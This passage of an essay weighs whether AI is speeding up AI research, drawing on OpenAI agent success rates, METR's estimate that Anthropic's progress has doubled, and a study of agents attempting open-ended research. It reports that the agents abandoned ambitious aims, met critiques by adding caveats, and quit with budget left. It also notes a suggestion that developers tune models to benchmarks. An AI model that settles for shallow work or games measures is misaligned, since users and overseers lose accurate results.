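The most important reply to Patel accepts that skill at coding may be a poor sign of general ability. A falling barometer indicates a storm without causing it. A lit match can cause a forest fire although it indicates nothing about how warm the forest is. Skill at coding could be like the match:

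1. Models become very good at writing code and running experiments, where developers can check the results.
2. AI companies use them to do AI research faster.
3. The faster research finds a way for models to learn on the job.
4. Models that learn this way acquire the remaining skills.

On this view, general AI could arrive soon even if hypothesis B (developers build competence domain by domain) is true of every model today. Evidence about transfer from coding to law or medicine would hardly matter. One would instead need to know whether AI speeds up AI research, including the part that leads to better learners.

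Patel finds the third step very implausible. People have failed for most of a century to find the method behind general intelligence, and he doubts that a system without a child's ability to learn will find it.

However, a builder does not need the abilities of what it builds. Engineers who could not fly designed aircraft, and evolution produced brains that learn within a lifetime, although it does not learn that way itself. Researchers can also measure how quickly a new model learns, which gives them a rough check in the search for better learning methods. This check is expensive because they may have to train a large model to find out whether an idea works at scale. Choosing the few ideas that deserve such a test is harder still, and it takes judgement.

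Patel's forecast could be too long even if AI only helped with the research. If AI doubled the speed of the relevant research, his further 5 to 10 years would become 2.5 to 5.

### What agents do at OpenAI

OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", by which it means a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still chose the priorities and judged which ideas to pursue, and very little of what the agents wrote was high-level planning. More than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least one human intervention.

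OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a November follow-up with the same main title, estimated how often agents finished tasks without human help. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%. The rates varied greatly between kinds of work. The table's figures for technical questions and for building environments come from *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT.

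| Kind of work | Completed without human help |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and evaluation | 29% |
| Writing code to run and serve finished models | 25% |

Checkability does not explain this order. Engineers can test code that serves a model and measure its speed, yet agents did worst on that work. The low rate for building environments is especially relevant to Patel's argument because task-by-task training would become much cheaper if agents could build the environments themselves.

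EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that researchers may have changed which tasks they gave the agents. For example, if every task in the two-to-four-hour band had been serving code in March, and 39% had been monitoring in October, the average success rate would have risen from 25% to 46% even if the agents had not improved. The real change in the mix was surely smaller, though OpenAI's September report found notable growth in monitoring and technical help. It also found that researchers were delegating longer and higher-level work, which would have lowered the rates. Some of the rise therefore probably reflects better agents, but the figures do not show how much.

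OpenAI also asked its researchers where the main ideas behind two models had come from. According to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación* (2026), pre-training researchers credited people with every central idea in GPT-6 Astra. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, they described working out some ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. One said Codex had found key insights. Another said the main idea was their own but worked well only after Codex suggested a change. Researchers in post-training and safety monitoring still credited people with all the ideas they named.

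The researchers clearly value the agents. In a survey of 101 employees, the median answer was to give up 40% of their team's staff, or 30% of its computing power, to keep the agents for three months. But OpenAI's models have not improved dramatically faster. iXBT reports that they gained 16.4 points a year after August 2025 on the company's internal version of Epoch AI's capability index. Epoch AI's own estimate is 14 points a year since late 2024. The first rate is 17% higher, and some of that gap may come from differences between the two versions of the index.

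### Anthropic's doubled pace

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not be surprised if the true factor were 1.3 or 3. On Anthropic's version of the capability index, the factor was 1.9 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Anthropic let METR staff work with its internal data and interview employees between August and October 2026.

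METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the current acceleration, and guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of it. If so, AI would have raised the pace by a factor of about 1.7. Staff told METR that AI mostly assists human researchers and does little research by itself.

Some well-informed people had expected a much smaller speed-up. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, recalls that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year, and that METR's own team had not expected a substantial one. He adds that outsiders could miss the acceleration because the record of public models can be read as a single jump when Claude Mythos Preview appeared, followed by the old pace. The acceleration becomes clear only when METR includes models that Anthropic has not released.

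The estimate has several weaknesses. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so readers must largely trust METR's conclusions. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), other reasonable choices in the analysis give factors from 1.1 to 2.9, and including all developers' models gives 1.4. The technology writer Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, thinks much of Anthropic's acceleration in the public record came from catching up with its rivals. He also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of it. The economist Robin Hanson, on his blog *Overcoming Bias*, lists other interpretations people have offered, including a one-time jump and developers tuning their models to the measures.

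The kind of task matters most for Patel's argument. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's own caution that the index covers easily checked tasks and may overstate real improvement. A doubled pace on such tasks supports the claim that AI speeds up research, but it does not show that the research is getting closer to models that learn on the job. Hypothesis B would also predict most of the gains where developers can check the work.

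Anthropic has also tried to measure automation directly. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, it estimated that Claude led 26% of its research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Claude models made the ratings. Mowshowitz quotes an extrapolation by Todd in which Claude leads the company's research by mid-2027 and is plausibly close to automating all of it by the end of that year. The extrapolation works only if the remaining work is about as easy to hand over as the first 26% was, but companies usually automate the easy parts first.

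### Engineering without judgement

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) asked the researchers behind two unpublished AI papers to write down their main research questions, then gave the questions to agents running on Claude Opus 4.8. Because the answers were unpublished, the agents could not look them up or remember them from training. The agents had six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computation. They did all the engineering themselves and wrote papers, which the original researchers reviewed and rejected outright.

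The team spent more than a hundred hours reading the agents' records to find out why, and described the reasons in an essay, *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*. The agents proposed some directions that impressed the reviewers, but abandoned them after tests on poor or artificial data. They gave up their most ambitious aims within a day and never fundamentally changed course afterwards. Automated reviews pointed out many of the faults that the experts later found, and the agents responded by adding caveats. Both agents stopped with more than half of their budget for model use unspent and hours left before the deadline.

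This is good evidence that skill at the checkable parts of research does not come with judgement. But it covers only two papers, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written what they were reading and may have preferred their own approach. The history of SWE-bench also suggests that an early failure may not last. Stronger models have come out since, and one OpenAI researcher, who still thought their own judgement was better than the agents', had no confidence that it would stay that way.

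Naam finds a similar gap between tests and real work at AI companies. After adjusting OpenAI's data for tasks that were ambiguous or impossible, he estimates that its agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes. METR's benchmark gives Claude Mythos Preview, an older model from another company, about four hours at the same success rate, which is 15 times as long. Part of the gap arises because METR bases its task times on generally skilled people, who are slower than experts working on their own project. Naam also finds that OpenAI's figure grew much more slowly from June to October than forecasts based on METR's trend imply.

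### How much a partial speed-up can do

Staff who used Anthropic's best internal model reported in informal polls that it made them around 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026). METR treats these answers as very weak evidence. But a large speed-up in some tasks is compatible with a doubling overall:

overall speed-up = 1 ÷ (share of work that stays as slow + share that gets faster ÷ how much faster)

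If half of the work becomes 12 times as fast and the other half stays the same, the overall speed-up is 1 ÷ (0.5 + 0.5/12), or about 1.85. Making the first half instantaneous would raise it only to 2. A reader of METR researcher Thomas Kwa's model describes the same limit for a company that spends half its time on work other than coding. To make research ten times as fast, AI would have to take over at least 90% of it, including much of the judgement that the agents in Kirgis and colleagues' study lacked. In its September report, OpenAI expects the tasks hardest to automate to take up more of its researchers' effort and become the bottlenecks. It names computing power as another limit.

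For progress to accelerate, research speed also has to grow faster than the difficulty of the next improvement. Suppose that each generation of models makes research 1.5 times as fast, and that each generation takes 1.2 times as much research as the one before. Each generation then takes 80% as long to arrive as the last (1.2 ÷ 1.5). Starting from six months, the intervals are 6, 4.8 and 3.8 months. If each generation instead takes 1.8 times as much research, the intervals are 6, 7.2 and 8.6 months, so progress slows even though AI keeps making research faster.

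Nobody knows which case is closer to the truth. METR saw no evidence of bottlenecks at Anthropic that would stop further progress within 12 months, but it is not confident in this view, which changed several times during the assessment. Patel mentions a less hopeful estimate by Toby Ord for one input, reinforcement learning. Ord inferred from OpenAI's published charts that a gain comparable to a new GPT generation would take about a million times as much reinforcement learning. The charts had few data points, and better methods could lower the figure.

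### Results that would favour each side

Patel admits that if someone had shown him Google's Gemini 3 in 2020, he would have been certain it could automate half of knowledge work. He thinks it is reasonable to revise a definition of general AI after such a surprise, and he expects to do so again. But his view is testable only if he and his critics agree in advance on what evidence would count against each side.

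| Measurement | Would favour Patel | Would favour his critics |
|---|---|---|
| Practice needed for an unfamiliar workplace task | About the same after training in many more environments | Much less, without training on that task |
| Experts' verdicts on agents' open-ended research | Rejection of one generation's papers after another | Acceptance by reviewers who do not know who wrote them |
| Source of the main ideas in new models | People, almost always | Agents, for a growing share |
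| Progress on work without automatic checks | The old pace, while checkable tasks speed up | A similar acceleration |

The most direct test of whether models will soon learn on the job is how much practice they need to learn a new one. A developer could train copies of one base model in 10, 100 and 1,000 different environments, using the same total compute for each, and then place each copy in an office whose software and procedures it had never seen. If the copy with the most varied training needed far fewer corrections to learn the job, task-by-task training would be a path to general AI. If all three needed the same number, Patel would be right that the training had added only the skills the developer chose to target.

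The results on open-ended research and on the source of ideas are relevant to the other route, in which AI finds the missing method before it can learn as people do. These results could count as evidence against Patel's view even if the three copies learned equally slowly.
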